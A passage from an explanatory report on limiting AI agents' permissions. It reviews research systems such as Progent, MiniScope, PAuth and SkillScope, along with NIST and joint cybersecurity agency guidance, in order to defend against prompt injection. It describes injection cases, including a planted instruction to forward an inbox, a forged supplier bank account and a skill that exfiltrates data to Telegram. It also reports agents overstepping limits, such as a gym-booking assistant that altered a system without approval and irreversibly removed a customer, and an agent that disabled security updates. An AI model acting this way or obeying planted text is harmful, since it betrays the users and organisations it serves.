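The rules against combinations follow the same reasoning as Willison's three conditions for data theft. One rule removes web access from any agent that can also read uploaded files. With the classifier in place, there was nothing for the rules to remove. Noyan also tested the rules without the classifier, as a fallback in case an attacker bypassed it. In three departments, they cut the risk points by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks. In the analytics department, 28 of 90 tasks lost the web access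 they needed because the department's role allowed reading uploaded files, although none of the 28 involved one. Noyan suggests enforcing the rules while the agent works, so that it loses web access only after opening an uploaded file, but has not tested this.

The evaluation included no attacks, and Noyan did not measure the delay the classifier adds. The training and test requests came from the same six departments, so the results do not show how well the classifier would work at another company.

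### Permissions that change during a task

Some requests do not contain enough information to set permissions at the start. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Nobody can tell what the list requires until the agent opens the email. Their system, Progent, would handle the request as follows:

1. A language model reads the request and writes a policy that allows only a search for Alice's email.
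2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes permission to read the messages, look up the user's Slack name and post there. This policy allows more than the old one, so it needs approval.
3. The agent finds the Slack name, and the model proposes allowing posts only to that name. Progent applies this change automatically because it only removes permissions.
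4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The policy does not allow the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt. If the planted text fools the model into proposing a new rule for sending email, that rule needs approval too.

Progent does not rely on a model to decide whether a new policy allows more. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect without approval only if:

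A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the two policies. Another ordinary program sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against the current policy.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool's results could still lead Progent's update step to relax the policy. The solver ensures that any such change needs approval. But whoever approves it has to tell Alice's to-do list from the planted instruction, and both arrive by email.

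Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to evaluate CaMeL. OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as both the agent and the policy writer.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| One policy, written from the request and never updated | 2.5% |
| Updated policy, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updated policy, with a careful person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

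Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it had seen any outside text. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so a person could realistically review them. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as without Progent. They don't give a separate count of wrongly refused calls or measure the added delay. On a second benchmark, ASB, which had ten scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9% without any handwritten rules. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones.

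The AgentDojo test measures Progent's control over actions better than its control over reading, because Shi and colleagues allowed the agent to use non-sensitive reading tools in every task. The main results are also old, since they come from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, acted as the agent, far fewer attacks succeeded even without Progent (6.8%), and Progent reduced that to 0.5%.

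*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) has no written policy and instead chooses which tools are available at each step. Tools that only read are normally available. A tool that changes something becomes available only when the agent tries to use it, and a second model then has to approve the call. In the paper's AgentDojo test, the agent used about a quarter of the tools available to it, and the unused tools were all lower-risk. Leaving read-only tools available while restricting the others is a reasonable way to prevent unwanted payments or deletions, but the Supabase demonstration showed how much harm can start with reading.

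### Finding the smallest OAuth scope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) sets an agent's permissions using the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already define. Each scope covers certain tool calls, and MiniScope treats a scope that covers more calls as more sensitive. The agent submits a plan, and an optimisation program, rather than a model, finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers every call in it. The user approves any scope that MiniScope does not already have permission to use. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and forwards only the calls that the approved scopes allow.

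Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications, some needing one call and others needing several services. They also asked language models to pick the smallest set of permissions for each request. Commercial models did so in 70% to 83% of cases, and open-source models in only 20% to 34%. MiniScope added 1% to 7% to the agent's running time. The evaluation focused on the size of the permission set, the delay and the effort for users, so it gives no attack success rate to compare with Progent's.

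In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm permissions 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. Zhu and colleagues note that this is better than a prompt for every call. Near 60%, though, users might still develop the approval fatigue that Anthropic measured among coding agent users.

MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions needed for the agent's plan, which may differ from what the user asked for. If the user asks for a summary and a planted instruction adds "forward the inbox" to the plan, MiniScope will correctly include the permission to send email. The user then has to notice that a summary should not require it.

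A task may also have more than one smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their solution is unique. Suppose the invoice agent can find a due date in either the accounting system or the clerk's mailbox. Either permission would be enough, and neither includes the other. A program can choose between them only if someone has decided which is more sensitive, and a company might reasonably disagree with a rule that counts calls.

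### Allowed actions with harmful arguments

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay an overdue bill from the stationery supplier. The system grants only the two permissions the task needs, to read that invoice and to make a payment. An attacker has planted a note in the invoice claiming that the supplier has changed banks, and the agent sends the money to the attacker's account. Removing unneeded permissions could not have prevented this, because the agent needed permission to pay. The harm came from the account number passed as an argument to the payment call.

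Many systems leave this gap open. The method in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) hides high-risk tools from an agent until the task requires them and someone has authorised their use. Iyer and Babu state that it does not stop bad arguments to an authorised tool. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes an audit which found that common frameworks for building agents limit the available tools but do not authorise each call by default.

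Progent can restrict arguments, but only if its policy mentions them. In the example with Alice's email, the final policy limits who can receive a Slack message but accepts any text in it. A planted instruction could therefore put a malicious link in the summary.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose a system called PAuth that checks the arguments too. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their account at Chase, another bank. PAuth handles the payment in four steps:

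1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at Chase translates the task into a short program. Ordinary software uses this program to work out the call that Chase should expect, a transfer to Citi of the balance divided by four.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi answers $1,200 and attaches a digital signature, so the agent cannot alter the figure.
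4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 to Citi. Chase checks Citi's signature, does the division and makes the transfer.

If the agent tries to send $301, or $300 to someone else, Chase asks the user. The authorisation covers only the task, and nobody had to approve a general permission to make transfers. The model at Chase uses the signed task and the tool descriptions, and has no access to web pages or emails that could contain planted instructions.

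Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most adapted from AgentDojo, and mainly used GPT-4.1 to translate them. They also sent 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth blocked all 634, meaning it would have asked the user about each one.

PAuth authorised only 71 of the 100 tasks in their original wording without asking the user. The other 29 left out a detail or required the agent to look it up elsewhere. One task said "check and update my rent payment" without giving the new rent. After the researchers added such details, PAuth authorised all 100. The results show that a model can translate a precise request reliably, but many people don't write precise requests. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent could fill in the details and ask the user to confirm the new wording, which would add a step at the start.

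Every service involved in a task has to translate it, and each translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 US cents on average, depending on the model. Sharma and colleagues don't report the delay this adds. Services would also have to adopt PAuth, or a company would have to run an intermediary for them. Each service sees the full text of the task, so a bank might learn what the user is buying and why.

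PAuth might not stop the false bank details in the stationery invoice. If the task tells the agent to use the account number on the invoice, the accounting service will sign that number even if an attacker supplied it. The signature proves where the number came from, but the company still has to check that the number belongs to the supplier. PAuth also cannot predict text that a model will write during the task, such as a summary, so it has to ask the user about a call that contains such text.

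### Why the results do not give a ranking

PAuth's perfect score does not show that it is more secure than Progent, because the two systems were tested differently. Shi and colleagues tested Progent by planting instructions and counting how often GPT-4o carried out the attack. Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth by sending the harmful calls themselves. Their method tests the check without depending on how easily a particular model is misled, but it does not measure how often an agent would make such calls.

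Betser and colleagues compare AgenTRIM with Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo, and report that AgenTRIM kept more tasks working while allowing few attacks. But they took the Progent and CaMeL results from those systems' own papers, so differences in models and settings could explain part of the gap. Shi and colleagues, for instance, left two of the travel attacks out of their Progent tests because they considered them outside its purpose. A company choosing a system would have to test the candidates on its own tasks, using the same current model and attacks for each.

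### Can a model be trusted to set the limits?

The main objection to these systems is that they replace one unreliable judgment with another. If a language model cannot be relied on to refuse a planted instruction, another model may also misread a request or be misled by an attacker. Noyan's classifier and the models Zhu and colleagues tested made many mistakes even without an attacker.

Agents can choose tools with more power than they need, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did this over 30% of the time. A separate system can also make mistakes, but its only job is to set limits. The designers offer three safeguards against those mistakes, and the table shows how they apply them.

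| System | When it sets limits | What enforces them | How planted text could still widen them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan's classifier | Before the agent starts | The service that issues credentials | By getting into the task description |
| Progent | At the start, with updates during the task | A program between the agent and its tools | By prompting an expansion that someone approves |
| AgenTRIM | At each step | Software around the agent and a second model | By influencing the progress summary that the second model reads |
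| MiniScope | When the agent submits a plan | A program that holds the credentials | By changing the plan, if the user approves the extra scope |
| PAuth | When the user submits the task | Each service | By getting into the text that the user signs |

**A fixed upper limit** on access applies whatever the model predicts. Noyan's classifier cannot grant more than the department's list allows, and a company can give Progent permanent rules that its model cannot override. But a fixed limit has to cover the access needed for every task, so it is as broad as a role. In Noyan's test, the department limits alone left 72% of the risk points in place, and an attacker who fooled the classifier could regain all the access those limits allow.

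**Setting permissions before the agent reads untrusted data** keeps most planted text away from the model that sets them. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this to coding agents. Its system, CapScope, predicts a limit for the whole task before any text from the code repository is available, and agents given part of the work can get permissions only within that limit. However, the request itself can contain untrusted text. Zhu and colleagues warn that users may paste in material from a web page or a customer's message. For example, a clerk might forward a supplier's email to the agent with the note "please deal with this", in which case most of the request is the supplier's text.

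**Enforcement outside the model** means that an ordinary program checks every call, and the agent cannot persuade it to make an exception. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests this part separately. The researchers listed the permitted actions and resources for each task themselves, and a service checked every request against that list. One version also tied the token to a secret key, so a stolen token would not work without the key. That version gave the right result in all eight planned checks, including one with a stolen token and one with an action outside the task.

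Software can reliably enforce a task's limits once someone has written them, even if they are mistaken. It also needs trustworthy information. Iyer and Babu's system, for example, makes the email tool available only after the system has recorded that the recipient is confirmed. In their tests, this worked as long as only trusted tools could make that record, but failed when an attacker could forge it with planted text.

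These safeguards limit the damage a mistaken prediction can do, but they do not make the prediction more accurate. For a company, the practical effect depends on how the system handles a missing permission. If the system prompts a person for approval, frequent mistakes lead to approval fatigue. If it denies access, the agent fails at part of its work, and users will press for a broader role.

### Permissions for agent skills

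Agents can also gain abilities from skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, that users install from public marketplaces. A skill gives an agent both the means to do a job and instructions for doing it, and its author may include steps the user never asked for.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called "deep-work" that records periods of concentrated work and charts them. A user might ask to see the chart for the past week, which only requires reading local records. But the skill also tells the agent to send the report to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram, along with details of the computer, its network settings and the commands the user has typed.

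Scanning for malicious software doesn't fully solve this problem, because the same step can be proper in one task and excessive in another. A skill that analyses a code repository may rightly send its report to a server if the user asks for that, but not if the user wants only a local summary. SkillScope therefore judges each step against particular tasks:

1. It maps the steps in the skill's instructions and code, and looks for any that do not fit the skill's stated purpose.
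2. It generates tasks that a user might give the skill and checks whether each task authorises the suspicious step.
3. It runs the skill again without that step. If the task still succeeds, the step was unnecessary.
4. It rewrites the skill so that an excessive step no longer runs by default, only when a task calls for it.

A step counts as excessive if the task does not authorise it or does not need it. Rerunning the task gives more direct evidence than predicting from the request, but the result still depends on which tasks SkillScope generates.

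Wu and colleagues first tested SkillScope's detection on 200 hand-labelled skills, half of which took excessive steps. It scored 94.53% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. They then collected skills from major marketplaces and analysed the 68,312 that remained after they removed duplicates and unavailable packages. SkillScope found suspicious steps in 8,328 skills and confirmed excessive ones in 6,590, nearly 10% of those analysed. Some of these skills may be malicious, while others may have careless authors who wrote instructions too broadly.

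In a further test, the skills took 88.56% fewer excessive steps after SkillScope rewrote them, and every legitimate task still succeeded. This measure differs from Progent's attack success rates because the unwanted steps came from the skills themselves, not from text planted in the agent's data.

A marketplace can run SkillScope before publishing a skill, or a user can run it before using one. Either way, the protection is part of the rewritten skill. If an excessive step was program code, the new condition can also be code, so enforcing it does not depend on the model's compliance. If the step was a written instruction, the condition may also be an instruction, which the model will usually but not always follow. An agent that runs skills from strangers therefore still needs narrow credentials and limits on its network access. With these restrictions, the "deep-work" skill could draw its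 chart but not send anything to Telegram.

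## What official guidance asks for and what organisations do

Systems such as Progent and PAuth are research prototypes, but companies are already connecting agents to email, databases and payment systems. Two official documents from 2026 cover how they should do this. In February, NIST asked how existing identity standards should apply to agents, and in May six cybersecurity agencies published joint advice. Both rely mainly on controls that security teams already use for people and ordinary programs.

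### Five categories of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the joint advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with two US agencies and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026), one of the US agencies, announced it on 1 May. The six agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories.

| Category | What can go wrong | One of the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
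| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings, not only those of the person asking |
| Design and configuration | Careless setup gives access that nobody intended | A support agent keeps relying on a permission check from start-up after an attacker has taken over one of its components |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts |
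| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents accept another agent's invented output as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents together produce a wrong payment, and their separate logs hide where the error began |

The categories overlap. In an example that the agencies file under behaviour, a company lets an agent write anywhere in the file system so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. This is also a privilege problem, because the agent had access it did not need for patching, and nothing limited it to what the insider was allowed to do.

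### A procurement agent with too much access

The agencies' main example of a privilege risk is an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents start relying on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. These actions trigger no alerts because they appear in the log as the work of a trusted agent.

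On identity, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own keys or certificates and keeping a registry of approved agents. Services should refuse any agent or key not in the registry. When an agent calls a service or another agent, both sides should prove who they are with certificates (mutual TLS). These measures would keep out an impostor, but they would do little in the procurement example, where the requests come from the genuine agent. The agencies also want agents to supply a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, but a manipulated agent could still supply it.

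Their advice on privilege would help more:

- Limit each agent to the minimum its task requires, and check its authorization on every request, not only at start-up.
- Issue just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions, and let credentials expire when the job is complete.
- Stop agents from changing their own privileges. If they delegate work, the delegation should have an expiry time and leave a record.
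- Give different agents the roles of "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them.
- Require a person's approval for actions that are costly to get wrong or hard to reverse. The designers or operators should decide which actions those are, not the agent.

With separate roles, the agent that reads suppliers' messages could not approve a payment, and the agent that pays would not read the messages. The attacker would have to get a false request through the handoff between the two, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed with CaMeL that this is possible. A person who must approve each large payment would then be the last check.

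The document contains more than 100 recommendations and no measurements of how well any of them work. It lists weak controls alongside strong ones. For example, the agencies recommend "do-not-do" rules and a clear order of priority among an agent's instructions, but acknowledge elsewhere that agents may bypass their instructions to reach a goal. An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it deploys any agent, including least privilege and short-lived credentials. A company that can't do everything at once would do well to start with those two.

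### Low-risk tasks first

In their introduction, the agencies set a limit, writing that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Later they treat such tasks as a starting point, recommending that organisations deploy agents in phases, with more access and autonomy as evaluations justify it and less after failures. TechInformed, a trade publication, also reads the advice as a starting point. The agencies' conclusion supports that reading, since it advises organisations to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks and, until standards mature, to value reversibility and containment above efficiency. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task could be dropped.

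Low-risk tasks can be hard to identify. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied the guidance to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The risk came from the assistant's ability to make such changes rather than from booking a gym class, which few people would call high-risk.

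The agencies' recommendations are not binding, and a disclaimer describes the material as general and rejects liability for losses from relying on it. The guidance may still influence what companies buy. TechInformed expects security, legal and procurement teams to ask tougher questions about products with broad default permissions or limited audit records.

### The standards NIST wants to try

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds working examples of security standards from commercial products. It proposed a project on agents in a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They are considering six standards, which would have these jobs in a company with an invoice agent:

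| Standard | What it would do for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Let the agent find and call the accounting service's tools |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Provide tokens that limit what the agent may do |
| OpenID Connect | Tell services which user has signed in |
| SPIFFE, with its software SPIRE | Give the running program a cryptographic identity |
| SCIM | Create, update and remove the agent's identity across the company's systems |
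| Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) | Decide access from attributes of users and data, not from a role alone |

Booth and colleagues also plan to apply existing NIST guidelines, including those on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. NIST (2026) finalised its token guidelines in September, so organisations can use them now.

The project would cover agents that a company runs itself for office work, security or software development. At first, it would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources. It might cover public-facing and personal agents later, so the gym assistant would initially fall outside it. It would also exclude language models without tools and systems that only retrieve documents for a model to use.

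Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", whether a policy could change when an agent gains tools, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several places. None of the six standards resolves the first question, because they cover how to express, deliver and enforce a permission but not how to decide what it should be. Noyan's classifier and Progent are attempts to automate that decision.

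Booth and colleagues also want to track where prompts and other inputs come from, so that a system can consider this before it lets an agent act. They do not describe any of the six standards as doing this.

### The consultation and the project's status

The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April 2026. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST drew on them for a blog post in August and published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), in October.

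The project has not yet produced a working example. Galluzzo still calls it "planned" in the description of a conference session on 10 November. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". (NCCoE now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper had "AI".) NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and accepts further feedback on a rolling basis. It intends to finish with a practice guide explaining how it built its example, so companies deploying agents in 2026 have to do so without that guide.

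### Extend existing identity systems or build new ones?

In NIST's August post, *Back to the Future*, Fisher and Galluzzo argue for extending what exists. They say most identity problems with agents are decades old: people share credentials, keys last too long and roles are too broad. They point to additions that already address some of these problems. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Rich Authorization Requests let an application request permissions more specific than a general scope. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the limits on a request from one agent to the next, so that authority shrinks as agents delegate.

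Aegis Labs (2026), which publishes its own specifications for agent identity, told NIST that existing systems do not extend cleanly to agents. It argued that companies designed those systems for people and service accounts, while agents are a third class of actor that needs its own authorization model. Hushmesh, which is developing an alternative, objected more broadly in a comment under NIST's post. When agents from several organisations work together, each organisation has to trust the others' administrators, infrastructure and key management. Hushmesh argues that these dependencies accumulate and that only a new foundation would let everyone verify them.

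A third commenter wrote that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". This is the strongest point on that side because it applies to the payment to a false bank account, where the agent needed the permission it misused. A new form of authorization such as PAuth, which approves one exact transfer, can sometimes help here. But PAuth still has to identify the user who signed the task, so it adds to existing identity systems rather than replacing them.

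The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Fisher and Galluzzo accept that the standards will have to evolve. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) covers responses to a separate NIST request about securing agents, and reports a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the foundation but are incomplete for agents. The two sides mostly disagree about which problem to solve first. NIST's answer is clearly right for a company whose agents share an administrator's long-lived key, but a company that has already given every agent a narrow, short-lived credential will gain more from authorization that takes the task into account.

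In its response to the same request, the OpenID Foundation (2026) offered another diagnosis, that users and agents expect detailed decisions from identity systems but the systems organisations have deployed are less mature. The PocketOS case fits, since OAuth has long allowed narrow scopes but Railway had none for domains alone. A new protocol would not have helped unless Railway had adopted it.

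It is also hard to tell which proposals extend existing protocols and which would replace them. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found two independent proposals for agent authorization that are both called AAuth. One, from Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. The other, from Dick Hardt, takes a rather different approach and now feeds into work at the OpenID Foundation. The IETF, which sets many internet standards, has further drafts in progress. A company buying products now can't know which of these will last.

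### What organisations do in practice

NIST's August post also gives the best description of current practice. It draws on the comments and on talks with people in the industry, and identifies five habits.

People commonly share their passwords with agents, so services cannot tell the agent from the person. Developers give agents long-lived keys and leave them in configuration files and logs. Companies grant agents broad roles. Employees run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, so the company has no central list of its agents. Many organisations also rely too heavily on human approval, which NIST compares to a known attack in which someone sends a victim so many login prompts that the victim accepts one.

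NIST's warning about approval is compatible with the six agencies' advice, because the agencies want approval for high-impact actions, while NIST objects to asking for approval every time an agent needs something new. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands also supports keeping approval prompts rare. NIST adds that an agent's questions can be a risk. MCP lets an agent ask the user for more information partway through a task, and an agent could use this to request a password.

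A commenter from the company Atsign wrote that each of these habits was once the fastest way to get an agent working "on a Friday afternoon". The commenter concluded that guidance won't change these habits and that the safe options have to be the easiest. Atsign makes a competing identity system and so has an interest in this argument, but Crane's choice of Railway token supports it.

### What a survey can show about harm

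NIST does not say how common these habits are. TechInformed cites an April 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, which found that 82% of enterprises had AI agents they did not know about and 65% had had incidents involving agents in the previous 12 months. Token Security, which sells tools for managing the identities of agents and other software, commissioned the survey. TechInformed does not give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions, so readers can't tell whether an "incident" meant a leaked database or an agent's refused request for a file.

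Even with a clear definition, the second figure would say little about how often agents cause harm, because it counts companies and not tasks. Suppose each task has the same independent probability p of causing an incident. A company that runs n tasks in a year will have at least one incident with probability:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

A result of 65% would mean that about one task in 96 caused an incident if every company ran 100 tasks, but about one in 9,500 if every company ran 10,000. The same 65% result could therefore come from agents that differ about 100-fold in how likely they are to cause an incident on each task.

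Survey questions about whether agents have "exceeded their intended scope" are weaker still. Many companies never write the intended scope down, so respondents must decide afterwards what they meant to allow. Some may count every attempt that an access check blocked, which is evidence of a control working, while others may count only actions that went through. The agent at PocketOS stayed within its token's permissions but went far beyond what anyone wanted, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it exceeded its scope.

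Respondents can also report only the incidents they noticed. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent used a valid credential to read a table and post a message, and a company without good logs might never have found out. If 82% of companies do have agents they did not know about, many incidents could be missing from the 65%. That figure could therefore be too high or too low, and nobody can correct it without knowing what each respondent counted.

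Records of what agents did are more useful. For example, AISI's report on its July 2026 test gives both the number of runs and the number that went wrong. A company could keep the same two counts for its own agents and record the permissions each agent held at the time.
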